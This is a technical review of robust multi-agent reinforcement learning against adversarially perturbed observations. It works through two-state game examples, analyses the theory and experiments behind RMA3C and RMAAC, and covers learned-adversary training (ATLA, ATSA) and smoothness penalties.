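Since no policy is best from every starting state, Han and colleagues propose averaging the worst-case return over starting states, weighted by how often each occurs. The robust agent policy is the joint policy with the highest average. They prove that one always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. Because discounting makes distant rewards almost irrelevant, a small change in the agents' action probabilities changes the worst-case return only slightly. The average is therefore a continuous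 function of the policy, and it reaches a maximum because the set of possible policies is closed and bounded.

They solve their game only for play that always starts in *s*₂. The best policy is then "always differently", with a return of 100. The general case takes a few lines of algebra.

Suppose the game starts in *s*₁ with probability *p*, and the adversaries always report *s*₁ to both agents. The agents can no longer distinguish the states, so they act alike with the same probability *q* at every step. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the expected returns from the two states. Each is the immediate reward plus 0.99 times the return from the next state:

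*V*₁ = *q*(1 + 0.99*V*₂) + (1 − *q*)(0.99*V*₁)

*V*₂ = (1 − *q*)(1 + 0.99*V*₂) + *q*(0.99*V*₁)

Adding the equations gives *V*₁ + *V*₂ = 1 + 0.99(*V*₁ + *V*₂), so the two returns always sum to 100. Subtracting them gives the difference *D* = *V*₁ − *V*₂:

*D* = (2*q* − 1) / (1 + 0.99(2*q* − 1))

The returns are therefore 50 + *D*/2 and 50 − *D*/2, and their average over starting states is 50 + (*p* − ½)*D*.

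*D* increases with *q*. It is −100 when the agents never act alike, 0 when they act alike half the time, and about 0.50 when they always act alike. If *p* is below ½, the factor (*p* − ½) is negative, so the agents do best with the smallest possible *D*, which they get by always acting differently. If *p* is above ½, they do best by always acting alike. If *p* is exactly ½, every value of *q* gives 50.

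These are the best returns against one particular pair of adversaries. The worst adversaries do at least as much damage, so no policy can have a higher worst-case return. "Always differently" and "always alike" reach this limit because they ignore the reports, so they are robust agent policies.

| Policy | Worst-case return, *p* = 0.2 | Worst-case return, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always differently | 80 | 20 |
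| Always alike | 49.85 | 50.15 |
| Random | 50 | 50 |
| Best policy for accurate observations | 0 | 0 |

The right choice matters much more in one half of the range than in the other. When most games start in *s*₂, it raises the return from 50 to 80. When most start in *s*₁, it adds only 0.15 to what random play earns, because the rewarded choice in *s*₁ moves the team out, whereas acting differently in *s*₂ brings a reward and keeps the team there. A wrong guess about *p* can greatly reduce the return. A team that expects *p* = 0.2 earns 20 if *p* is actually 0.8.

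The average also hides the fact that, at *p* = 0.2, the robust agent policy earns nothing in one game out of five. Random play is best for a designer who cares most about the worse of the two starts. The worst-case returns from the two states cannot sum to more than 100, so the lower one cannot exceed 50, and random play reaches 50 from both.

Robustness can also lower the return when nobody attacks. At *p* = 0.2, with accurate observations, the robust agent policy earns 80 and the policy designed for accurate observations earns 100. Suppose a faulty link swaps agent 2's observation at random in a fraction *b* of the steps. The policy designed for accurate observations earns a reward in the other steps, so its expected return is 100(1 − *b*), which is higher than the robust agent policy's when *b* is below 0.2. The robust agent policy is better only if errors are more frequent than that or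 if someone chooses them to do harm.

All these results assume that agents act only on the latest report. If a team always starts in *s*₁ and can count time steps, its agents could choose matching actions at the first step and non-matching actions at every later step, and earn 100 without observing anything. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) notes that most earlier work excludes policies that use past observations.

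### Why a fixed observation rule leads to opposite policies

A Dec-POMDP has a fixed observation rule, so a designer who uses one has to guess what the adversaries will do. Han and colleagues prove that their model becomes a Dec-POMDP once the adversaries' policies are fixed, but their game shows why this result does not help much.

If the designer assumes accurate reports, the best policy is to act alike on seeing *s*₁ and differently on seeing *s*₂. If the designer assumes swapped reports, the best policy is the reverse. Each policy earns 100 under the type of reporting it was designed for and 0 under the other.

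The adversaries choose their reports after the team has chosen its policy. They defeat a policy designed for accurate reports by swapping the states, and one designed for swapped reports by reporting the true state. A designer who keeps solving a new Dec-POMDP for the adversaries' latest behaviour will switch between the same two policies forever.

The designer can find a robust agent policy in this game by assuming one fixed rule, that both agents always see *s*₁. The best policy that uses only the latest report is then "always differently" or "always alike", depending on *p*. But to know that this is the right rule to assume, the designer must first solve the game against adversaries that respond to the policy.

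### The single-agent model behind the game

The idea comes from research on single agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary sees the true state *s* and reports to the agent a state ν(*s*) from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues point out that many real attacks fit this description, because a deployed policy network no longer changes and the attack computes the same perturbation each time the same state occurs.

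They show how to calculate the worst-case return of a fixed agent policy. The procedure starts with any estimate of the return from each state. For every true state, it finds the permitted report that leads to the lowest immediate reward plus discounted future return, and takes that sum as the new estimate. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the estimates converge. The procedure evaluates one policy but does not find the best one.

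They then use a game with three states to prove that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state in a cycle. It earns 1 for leaving *S*₁ or for staying in *S*₂ or *S*₃. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy for accurate observations earns 100 from every state when observations are accurate, but 0 when an adversary can report any state. Random play earns 50 from every state. Always staying earns 0 from *S*₁ and 100 from the other two, while always moving earns about 33 to 34 from each.

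Han and colleagues' game has almost the same structure, except that the two agents choose different actions instead of staying and the same action instead of moving. The conflict between starting states therefore doesn't depend on teamwork and would remain even if one controller chose both agents' actions.

The members of a team, unlike a single agent, can receive different reports at the same time. Suppose agent 1 chooses *a*₁ on seeing *s*₁ and *a*₂ on seeing *s*₂, while agent 2 does the opposite. When both receive the same report, true or false, they choose different actions. If the adversaries report *s*₁ to agent 1 and *s*₂ to agent 2, both choose *a*₁. By choosing when to send different reports, the adversaries can reduce the return to 0 from either state.

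Han and colleagues overlook this in their list of the 16 deterministic policies. They assign a worst-case return of 100 from *s*₂ to every policy whose agents act differently in both states, including this one. But only the four policies in which both agents ignore their observations are safe. In the other 12, at least one agent's action depends on its report, so its adversary can control whether the agents act alike and always ensure that the team earns nothing. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that no policy is best from both states.

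### Robust equilibrium

He and colleagues instead seek what they call a robust equilibrium, a set of policies for all agents and adversaries in which none of them can gain, from any starting state, by changing only its own policy. Their model, the Markov game with state perturbation adversaries, also allows each agent to have its own reward. Each adversary receives the negative of its agent's reward.

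They argue that a worst-case objective suits a single agent or a team with one shared reward, but not agents with different interests. Such agents have no single return to maximise, so an equilibrium is a natural substitute. But their proof that an equilibrium exists requires a shared reward, the case in which they consider the worst-case objective natural.

In Han and colleagues' game, random play is a robust equilibrium. If one agent chooses at random, the two agents act alike with probability ½ whatever the other does, so neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The adversaries cannot gain either, because the agents ignore their reports. At *p* = 0.2, random play earns 50 and the robust agent policy earns 80, but the agents could reach 80 only by changing their policies together.

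He and colleagues tested their approach on a nearly identical game. The rewards are the same, but the team changes state only when it earns a reward. They identify random play, with a return of 50, as a robust equilibrium, and their learning algorithm reached a return of 49.99 after about 7,000 steps. In their tests, random play did better than a policy designed for accurate observations when adversaries altered more than half of the observations. By the same calculation as before, the other policy earns 100(1 − *b*) when the adversaries alter a fraction *b* of the observations, so it would have done better than random play if they had altered fewer than half.

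### What the bijection assumption says

He and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists if five conditions hold. Rewards must be bounded, the sets of states and actions must be finite, the rules must not change over time, and all agents must share one reward. The fifth condition concerns the perturbation function *f*, which produces false observations by turning the true state *s* and an adversary's chosen action *b* into the report *f*(*s*, *b*). For example, *b* could be an error added to a measured position. For any fixed *s*, *f*(*s*, ·) must be a bijection.

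This means that, for a given true state, every permitted report comes from exactly one adversary action. The condition does not restrict how reports in one state relate to reports in another. In the two-state games, each adversary can either leave the observation alone or flip it. From *s*₁ these actions produce *s*₁ and *s*₂, and from *s*₂ they produce *s*₂ and *s*₁, so the condition holds.

He and colleagues infer from the condition that adversaries with deterministic policies "provide a permutation on the state space", which would mean that different true states always lead to different reports. This does not follow, because an adversary that flips the observation in *s*₁ and leaves it alone in *s*₂ reports *s*₂ in both states. Han and colleagues also describe the condition in this stronger form, as a bijective mapping for adversary policies.

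Whether real sensors satisfy the condition depends on the version of the condition. As written, it is easy to satisfy, because adding different errors to a distance gives different readings unless several errors push the sensor to its maximum reading. Treating those errors as a single action solves that problem.

The stronger version excludes many ordinary faults. A frozen sensor gives the same reading in every state, a range finder with a three-metre limit cannot distinguish four metres from five, and a sensor that rounds its readings gives nearby states the same reading. The stronger version does allow a constant offset, because a sensor that always reads 0.1 m too far still gives each distance its own reading. An agent that knew the offset could subtract it to recover the true distance.

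The theorem does not cover their larger experiments in any case, because these use the particle environments, where positions are continuous and the number of states is infinite. In one version, the adversary sets only the mean of Gaussian noise, so the same action can produce many different reports.

### Does an equilibrium have to exist?

Han and colleagues state the opposite theorem, that a robust equilibrium (which they call a robust total Nash equilibrium) need not exist even with finitely many states and actions and a shared reward. Their group of seven includes all six people who wrote the paper by He and colleagues. Han and colleagues present the two results as compatible because they believe the existence proof depends on the stronger version of the bijection condition.

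Han and colleagues' counterexample keeps the rewards of the first game but changes the transitions so that acting alike always leads to *s*₁ and acting differently always leads to *s*₂. A team that starts in *s*₁ can earn 100 by always acting alike, and one that starts in *s*₂ can earn 100 by always acting differently. Han and colleagues argue that an equilibrium from either state requires the agents to follow the strategy that earns 100 from that state. No policy can follow both strategies, so they conclude that no policy is an equilibrium from both states.

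The counterexample fails because random play is an equilibrium in this game too. If one agent chooses at random, the other cannot change the probability that they act alike, and the adversaries' reports have no effect. Starting from either state, no player gains by deviating alone, which is all the definition of equilibrium requires. Han and colleagues treat the best joint policy from each state as the only possible equilibrium.

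A small change repairs it. Agent 1 now chooses directly between "alike" and "differently", and agent 2's actions have no effect. Whatever the adversary does, agent 1 can get a return of 100 from *s*₁ by always choosing "alike", and 100 from *s*₂ by always choosing "differently". In an equilibrium agent 1 can't gain by deviating, so its policy would have to get 100 from both states. That requires choosing "alike" in *s*₁ and "differently" in *s*₂ every time, which is possible only if agent 1 relies on the reports. But the adversary could then gain by reversing its reports, which would reduce the return to 0, so there is no equilibrium.

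Han and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct, although their example does not establish it. The repaired game also contradicts the existence theorem of He and colleagues. The game meets all five of the theorem's conditions, since it has a shared reward and finitely many states and actions, and its adversary can either leave the observation alone or flip it. The theorem would still fail under the stronger version of the bijection condition, because the argument relies only on accurate and swapped reports, and both give each state its own report.

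The error is in how the proof combines the solutions for different states. For each true state, He and colleagues set up a game in which one player picks the reports and another responds with the agents' actions. They solve each game and join the solutions into one policy. This works in an ordinary Markov game, where agents know the true state and can follow a different rule in each. With false observations, an agent must respond to a report of *s*₁ in the same way whether or not the report is true. Han and colleagues make this objection when they explain why the usual proof does not carry over. In the repaired game, solving each state separately gives a return of 100 from both starting states, but no single policy can achieve this against the adversary.

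An equilibrium always exists if the adversaries apply a fixed one-to-one relabelling of the states. Han and colleagues prove that the game is then an ordinary Markov game with renamed states. But such adversaries cannot respond to the team's policy, so this case leaves out the threat the model was meant to describe.

### How good an equilibrium is

Even when a robust equilibrium exists, a team may be able to do far better. The three games with two active agents have the same rewards and differ only in which state comes next. Random play is an equilibrium worth 50 in all three. The table gives worst-case returns from *s*₁ and *s*₂, with He and colleagues' states renamed to match.

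| Game | Always alike | Always differently | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, first game: acting alike changes the state | 50.25 / 49.75 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| Han and colleagues, counterexample: acting alike leads to *s*₁, differently to *s*₂ | 100 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| He and colleagues: earning a reward changes the state | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 50 / 50 |

In the game that He and colleagues used, random play is a good choice because any fixed habit leaves the team stuck in a state where it earns nothing. If both starts are equally likely, random play is also a robust agent policy. In the counterexample, random play still meets the definition of an equilibrium, but it loses half the possible return from both states. The agents could earn at least 99 from both states by settling on either habit, whatever the adversaries report, yet neither habit is an equilibrium. If the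 agents always act alike and start in *s*₂, for instance, either of them could raise the return from 99 to 100 by switching to the other action.

This difference matters for training because both groups turned their goals into algorithms for neural networks. RMAAC, by He and colleagues, is designed to find a robust equilibrium, and RMA3C, by Han and colleagues, a robust agent policy. When agents share a reward, the robust agent policy is the better target, since it always exists in finite games and no other policy has a higher average worst-case return. But it can be hard to find. When one agent plays at random in these games, the other's choices don't affect the return, so an algorithm that adjusts one agent at a time gets no signal that changing both together would increase the team's return.

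## Training teams against learned adversaries

RMAAC and RMA3C aim for different solutions, but they train neural networks in almost the same way. During training, each agent has its own adversary network, which learns to lower the return by perturbing the agent's observation within the budget, while the agent's network learns to raise it. The adversaries are not used after training, and the agents act on whatever observations they receive.

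### The single-agent method behind both algorithms

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for single agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* and called it ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). Zhang and Chen had also led the earlier work on the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's task is a single-agent problem, and the same is true against a fixed team. The adversary's action is the false state *ŝ* that it reports. The next state is *s*′ with probability Σₐ π(*a* | *ŝ*) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. Training requires many interactions with the agent but not the gradients of the agent's network.

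The resulting attack was stronger than earlier ones. An earlier attack made two simulated walking robots stop moving, which left them with less than a tenth of their usual reward. The learned adversary made them move backwards and earn a large negative reward. It also lowered the reward of agents that an earlier defence had made more robust.

ATLA alternates between training the adversary against the current agent and training the agent against the current adversary. Earlier researchers had trained agents on gradient attacks with unreliable results, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the weakness of those attacks.

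"Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary" distinguishes two reasons why an agent may fail. Its network may misread a slightly altered input, or its policy may be fragile even if the network works perfectly. The paper illustrates the fragile policy with an agent that moves around a grid and looks up its actions in a table instead of using a neural network. The agent easily reaches its target when its observations are accurate, but an adversary that can only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one can still repeatedly steer it into a trap. Penalties that make a network respond smoothly to its inputs address misreading, while alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) is meant to fix the policy.

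*SAJA* (2025), which presents an attack on both states and actions, describes a version of ATLA for teams. In this version, a separate MAPPO learner receives the accurate observations, outputs a perturbation and earns the negative of the team's reward. RMAAC and RMA3C build on MADDPG's actors and critics instead.

### One round of training in a team

At each time step, both algorithms go through the same stages:

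1. Each adversary network receives the true state *s* and outputs a perturbation, which the program cuts back if it exceeds the budget. The agent receives the resulting false state *s̃*ᵢ.
2. Each agent's actor turns *s̃*ᵢ into an action, with some random noise added for exploration.
3. The environment moves from the true state to the next one and gives out rewards. The program stores the step in a memory that holds up to a million of them.
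4. The critic, which receives the true state and all agents' actions, learns to predict the return from a random batch of 1,024 stored steps.
5. Each actor changes its weights to raise the critic's estimate, and each adversary changes its weights to lower it. They repeat this 20 times.

RMA3C's objective is the robust agent policy. Han and colleagues show that finding it is equivalent to solving

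max over π, min over χ, of Σ Pr(*s*₀) *V*(*s*₀; π, χ),

where π is the agents' joint policy, χ is the adversaries' joint policy, Pr(*s*₀) is the probability of starting in *s*₀, and *V* is the expected return from there.

The critic can be differentiated, so the program can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect its estimate. Let θᵢ be the weights of agent *i*'s actor πᵢ, and ωᵢ the weights of its adversary ρᵢ. The adversary outputs *b*ᵢ = ρᵢ(*s*), and the perturbation function *f* turns this into the false state *s̃*ᵢ = *f*(*s*, *b*ᵢ). For networks without random outputs, He and colleagues derive these gradients for RMAAC, averaged over the batch:

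agent: (∂*q*ᵢ/∂*a*ᵢ)(∂πᵢ/∂θᵢ)

adversary: [∂*q*ᵢ/∂*b*ᵢ + (∂*q*ᵢ/∂*a*ᵢ)(∂πᵢ/∂*s̃*ᵢ)(∂*f*/∂*b*ᵢ)] (∂ρᵢ/∂ωᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the critic's estimate of agent *i*'s return. The agent adds a small multiple of its gradient to its weights, and the adversary subtracts a small multiple of its own. The long product in the adversary's gradient measures the attack's effect through the agent's action. Changing *b*ᵢ changes the false state, which changes the agent's action, which changes the return. The term ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*b*ᵢ appears because RMAAC's critic also receives the adversaries' outputs. If perturbations affect only observations, this term would be zero for an accurate critic, since the true state and the actions already determine what happens next. RMA3C omits the term because its critic *Q*(*s*, *a*) depends only on the true state and the actions, so the adversary's gradient includes only the effect through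 the agent's action.

In the crossing, suppose the blue robot passes the green one 0.1 m closer for every 0.1 m added to green's reported distance, and the critic estimates that each 0.1 m of lost clearance lowers the return by 2 points. Overstating green's distance by 0.1 m then lowers the team's return by 2 points, so the adversary increases the error until it reaches the budget. Blue's gradient updates instead make it leave more room for any given report. Once blue has allowed for the largest possible error, leaving more room brings no benefit.

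He and colleagues also give gradients for networks that sample their outputs at random, but the adversary's gradient has one term too many. When an adversary samples *b*ᵢ, changing its weights changes only the probability of each *b*ᵢ. The standard policy gradient already accounts for this, so the extra term for the path through the agent's action counts the same effect twice. Their pseudocode uses the version without random outputs, for which the formula is correct.

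### Why the two learners may not settle

Opposing gradient steps can fail to converge even in a simple game. Suppose the return is *x* times *y*, where the agent chooses *x* and the adversary chooses *y*. The solution is for both to be zero, because neither can then gain by changing its own number. If they start anywhere else, and at each step the agent adds 0.1*y* to *x* while the adversary subtracts 0.1*x* from *y*, the two numbers circle the solution and move about 0.5% further from it each time. After 100 steps, they are 64% further away than when they started.

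Han and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser may not converge on these problems, but they use it because no better alternative is widely accepted. Their existence proof also doesn't cover the particle environments.

The adversary may also learn too slowly. The objective compares policies by their return against the worst adversary for each, so the adversary should have time to find the worst perturbations before the policy changes again. But its learning rate is only a tenth of the agents' in RMA3C, at 0.001, and half of the agents' in RMAAC. As a result, the agents may train against perturbations that exploit weaknesses they no longer have.

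### Results in the particle environments

Han and colleagues tested RMA3C on four tasks. Cooperative navigation has three agents and three landmarks. In exchange target, each of two agents knows only the other's destination and has to communicate it. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent gets in its way. In physical deception, two agents have to reach a target without revealing to an opponent which landmark is the target.

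The experiments compared RMA3C with MADDPG, MAPPO and M3DDPG. M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, trains each agent as though all the others chose the worst possible actions for it, but it assumes that observations are correct. None of the three baselines defends against false observations.

The budget was 1.0 under the maximum norm. The random noise came from a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1. The adversarial test used the adversaries saved at the end of RMA3C's training against all four methods. The scores are average rewards over 2,000 episodes of 25 steps and ten runs, and higher is better. MAPPO's code worked only for fully cooperative tasks.

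| Task and observations | MADDPG | M3DDPG | MAPPO | RMA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, accurate | −388.59 | −390.94 | −381.70 | not reported |
| Cooperative navigation, random noise | −487.67 | −478.96 | −523.83 | −390.20 |
| Cooperative navigation, learned adversary | −537.56 | −515.85 | −572.39 | −400.82 |
| Exchange target, accurate | −45.79 | −39.55 | −37.62 | not reported |
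| Exchange target, random noise | −55.79 | −54.40 | −86.51 | −46.23 |
| Exchange target, learned adversary | −71.65 | −70.68 | −109.26 | −50.23 |
| Keep-away, accurate | −8.80 | −8.54 | – | not reported |
| Keep-away, random noise | −11.21 | −11.28 | – | −9.02 |
| Keep-away, learned adversary | −14.72 | −13.51 | – | −9.64 |
| Physical deception, accurate | 3.03 | 2.12 | – | not reported |
| Physical deception, random noise | 1.24 | 1.30 | – | 2.48 |
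| Physical deception, learned adversary | −0.95 | −0.70 | – | 1.23 |

RMA3C had the highest score in every test with perturbed observations. In cooperative navigation, the learned adversary lowered MADDPG's score by 149 points. Under the same adversary, RMA3C scored only 12 points below MADDPG with accurate observations.

The paper's abstract-style summary of these results is less representative. Han and colleagues report rewards up to 46.56% higher than the baselines under random noise and up to 54.02% higher under the learned adversary. Both figures come from comparing RMA3C with MAPPO in exchange target, where MAPPO did unusually badly. Under noise, for instance, the gap of 40.28 points is 46.56% of MAPPO's −86.51. A third figure, 58.46% for scores during training, comes from the same pairing. Against the best baseline in each of the first three tasks, the lead was 15% to 20% under noise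 and 22% to 29% under the adversary. (Physical deception has scores close to zero, so percentages there mean little. By the same arithmetic, RMA3C's lead over MADDPG under noise would be 100%.)

Percentage improvements in a negative reward also depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. Under the learned adversary, RMA3C beat MADDPG by 25% in cooperative navigation. Subtracting another 10 points at every step would have reduced that lead to 17%, even with the same behaviour.

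Han and colleagues report a spread for each score, such as ±72.28 for MADDPG under noise in cooperative navigation, but don't say whether it measures variation across episodes or across runs. If it measures variation across the ten runs, RMA3C's 97-point lead over MADDPG in that test is still clear, but the 9.6-point lead in exchange target could be due to chance.

RMA3C's advantage shrank in a larger team. With six agents in cooperative navigation and the learned adversary active, RMA3C scored −3,079 and MAPPO −3,122, a difference of 1.4%. MADDPG scored −3,405 and M3DDPG −3,452. MAPPO had been the weakest of the four with three agents, so the ranking of the baselines changes with team size.

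### How much of the gain comes from the adversary

Han and colleagues also trained the baselines with RMA3C's saved adversaries active from the start. In cooperative navigation, MADDPG's average reward over the last 1,000 episodes of this training was −548.80, compared with −401.7 for RMA3C at the end of its own training.

This is surprising because the saved adversaries no longer changed. MADDPG faced a fixed observation rule, which should be easier than an adversary that keeps adapting. RMA3C found a policy that earns about −401 against these adversaries. Both methods use networks with the same number and size of hidden layers, so MADDPG could have represented a policy at least as good, but its training didn't find one.

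Several differences between the methods could explain this. RMA3C's critic receives the true state, while MADDPG's critic normally receives the agents' observations and may have received false ones. RMA3C takes 20 gradient steps per update, and the paper lists no equivalent for the baselines. Its adversaries also start untrained and become harmful gradually, which gives the agents time to adapt. The paper also gives conflicting lengths for training, with 100,000 episodes for the adversaries in the main text and 10,000 for every method in the list of settings.

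The results under random noise also leave it unclear how much RMA3C's adversaries contribute. The baselines scored much lower than RMA3C, even though they had training runs with random noise and RMA3C had none. Training MADDPG on random noise, with a critic that receives the true state, would show how much the adversaries contribute beyond RMA3C's other advantages. Han and colleagues don't report such a test.

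### What robustness costs when observations are accurate

The published results for RMA3C do not include its return with accurate observations. In cooperative navigation, it scores −390.20 under random noise, which is close to the baselines' scores with accurate observations, so its own score with accurate observations is probably not much lower than theirs. In exchange target, it scores −46.23 under noise, which is further from MAPPO's −37.62 with accurate observations. Only a test of RMA3C with accurate observations would show whether noise or caution causes this difference.

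He and colleagues did run this test for RMAAC, with a budget of 0.5. They trained two versions. In one, the adversary's output is added directly to the state. In the other, it sets the mean of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The tests covered cooperative communication (agents must tell each other where to go), cooperative navigation, physical deception, keep-away, and predator-prey (slower agents chase faster ones around obstacles).

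When RMAAC's own adversaries perturbed the observations, RMAAC beat MADDPG and M3DDPG in all five of these tasks, except in keep-away when the adversary's output was added directly to the observations. With accurate observations, it beat both baselines only in predator-prey, including a larger version with two prey and six predators. Under standard Gaussian noise, it was ahead in three of the five tasks and about level in cooperative navigation.

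Training for the worst case lowers return when observations are clean, because an agent cannot tell whether a report is accurate and so must always leave room for error, like the robot that keeps a gap of 0.6 m. He et al. compare this to robust optimisation, where solutions that do best in the worst case often do worse when nothing goes wrong.

A larger budget makes the agent leave a wider margin for error. A team trained for errors of up to 0.5 gives up some reward on every run, even if its sensors are never wrong by more than 0.05. He and colleagues trained RMAAC with budgets from 0.01 to 2 in three tasks. Average rewards during training were similar for budgets up to 0.1 and lowest at 2. However, the adversaries were active in these runs, so the lower rewards reflect both stronger perturbations and more cautious policies. Measuring each trained policy's return on clean observations would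 separate the two effects.

If the budget is too large, the safest policy may be to ignore observations altogether, as in the two-state game.

### Testing a policy against its own training adversary

In both papers, the main test uses adversaries from the method's own training. Han and colleagues describe theirs as representing the optimal adversaries, and He and colleagues call the result an "optimally disturbed environment". Neither group trained new adversaries against the finished policies, so neither measured how badly they can fail.

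The two-state game shows how this can make one team look more robust than another when it isn't. Against adversaries that always swap the two states, a team trained on swapped reports earns 100 and a team trained on accurate reports earns 0. But the first team earns 0 when reports are accurate, so both teams have the same worst case. Their results differ in the test only because the first team was trained on the attack that the test uses.

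The test is also biased in the baselines' favor, because its adversaries learned to exploit RMA3C's policies rather than theirs. An adversary trained against MADDPG would probably push MADDPG's return below −537.56. The test likely overstates RMA3C's robust return as well, because RMA3C's agents have adapted to these adversaries. Whether RMA3C's lead would grow or shrink against new adversaries depends on which overstatement is larger, and we can't determine that from the published scores.

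RMA3C's score probably overstates its worst-case performance by a lot. In cooperative navigation, agents and landmarks start at random positions between −1 and 1 on each axis, and the adversary's budget is 1.0. When an agent is less than 1 away from a landmark along each axis, the adversary can therefore report that the agent is already on it. Agents that act only on the latest report would probably be unable to cover the landmarks under such reports, yet RMA3C lost only about 11 points compared with random noise. This is probably because its adversary never learned the most harmful reports.

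The appendices do little to resolve this. Han and colleagues use random noise and the same saved adversaries throughout. He and colleagues go further and test RMAAC on four other kinds of perturbation in three tasks:

- Gaussian noise with a mean set by an adversary from an earlier point in RMAAC's training
- Laplace noise with a mean set by the fully trained adversary
- uniform noise within the budget
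- Gaussian noise with a mean of zero

RMAAC had the highest average reward under all four test conditions in cooperative communication and predator-prey. In cooperative navigation, it was ahead only under the two conditions that use its own adversaries. He and colleagues describe its performance there under uniform and zero-mean Gaussian noise as close to that of the baselines.

RMAAC also stayed ahead in all three tasks when the test budget was varied from 0.01 to 2, but the trained adversary was the same each time. None of these tests uses a gradient attack. In the version with Gaussian noise, the random part is larger than the deliberate part, since the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the budget for its mean is 0.5. The agents may have done well there largely because they learned to cope with heavy noise.

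A fairer test would freeze each finished policy, train several new adversaries against it from different random starts, and report the policy's lowest return against any of them. The first half of ATLA already provides the method. This test would treat every policy the same way, but it may require several extra training runs per policy and would still give only an upper limit on the worst-case return. AdapAM's success against StarCraft teams that had trained with varied attackers suggests that a new attacker can be effective even against such teams.

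Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied ATLA to QMIX teams in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*. They also tested policies trained against one attack on other attacks, which checks whether robustness transfers in a way that testing against the training adversary cannot.

### Training against an adversary that varies its attacks

Agents can also adapt too closely to one adversary during training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* that existing methods often have this problem. Their method, ATSA, trains an adversary to vary its behavior.

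ATSA splits the adversary into a director, which selects how the agents' choice of actions should change, and a generator, which finds false observations to bring about that change. A loss function measures the difference between the intended change and the one achieved. PAAD, a related method for training a defence, also splits the work. As *SAJA* describes it, one network picks the most harmful action in the current state, a gradient search finds a perturbation that leads the agent to take it, and the agent then trains on the perturbed state.

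ATSA's director is trained both to lower the team's reward and to maximise the entropy of its own policy, a measure of how random its choices are. For a single decision, this makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(harm/α), where α sets the weight given to entropy. If one option lowers the team's reward by 10 points and another by 9, a director with α = 1 picks the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. Without the entropy goal, it would always pick the first, and the agents might never learn to handle the second.

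The two-state game shows why this can help. Suppose the adversaries report either state with equal probability, separately for each agent, instead of always swapping the states. The reports then contain no information. Unless both starting states are equally likely, the team's best response is the robust agent policy, which ignores the reports.

However, randomness makes the adversary weaker against any particular policy. Random reports reduce the return of the policy designed for accurate observations from 100 to 50, whereas swapped reports reduce it to 0. Too much randomness would make ATSA equivalent to training on noise, while too little could let the agents overfit again.

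Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum and leads to the optimal adversary. The proof concerns the attack and doesn't guarantee that the team will learn the most robust policy. In their tests on StarCraft II and autonomous driving, ATSA withstood various kinds of perturbation and outperformed earlier methods. It also performed very well with accurate observations, which RMAAC had mostly failed to do. One possible reason is that a director with varied choices sometimes picks mild perturbations, so the agents also practise on nearly correct observations.

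*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which trains teams against an adversary that selects which malfunctions to cause, to prepare them for the failures that matter most. This could reduce the loss of clean return, since agents that face fewer faults have less reason to be cautious all the time. But the faults affect how agents carry out their policies and leave their observations accurate, so a team trained this way may still be vulnerable to a falsified sensor.

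## Training policies to change little when inputs change little

False observations can do harm only by changing what agents do. A second family of defences therefore adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with how much an agent's action probabilities would change if its observation were perturbed within the budget. These defences work without adversary networks. The agents still act on accurate observations during training, but the program also computes the policy's output for a perturbed copy of each observation and penalises the difference between the two outputs.

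Zhang and colleagues proposed this penalty for single agents in 2020, after finding that simply training on attacked observations could make a policy perform much worse. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent attacked during half of its training steps earned a reward of only 174 with accurate observations, while an ordinary agent earned 3,168. Agents trained with the penalty earned at least 3,523. Under the most damaging of five attacks, they earned at least 1,224, compared with 733 for the ordinary agent.

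### What a limited slope guarantees

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, write the penalty for an agent with policy π and observation *o* as

*R*(*o*) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *D*(π(*o* + δ), π(*o*)),

where δ is the perturbation, ε is the budget and *D* measures how far apart two outputs are. For policies that choose at random, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For deterministic policies, it is the distance between the two outputs. Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times the average penalty, summed over the agents. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters compared with reward. If it is very large, the best an agent can do is ignore its observations, which brings the penalty to zero.

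A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input, so *K* limits its slope. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. The penalty only discourages steep slopes around the observations that occur in training, without computing the constant.

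If the slope of the blue robot's policy is at most 0.5 per metre and the green robot's reported position is wrong by 0.1 m, the changes in blue's action probabilities add up to at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. For example, the probability of braking could fall from 60% to 57.5% and that of driving on could rise from 40% to 42.5%.

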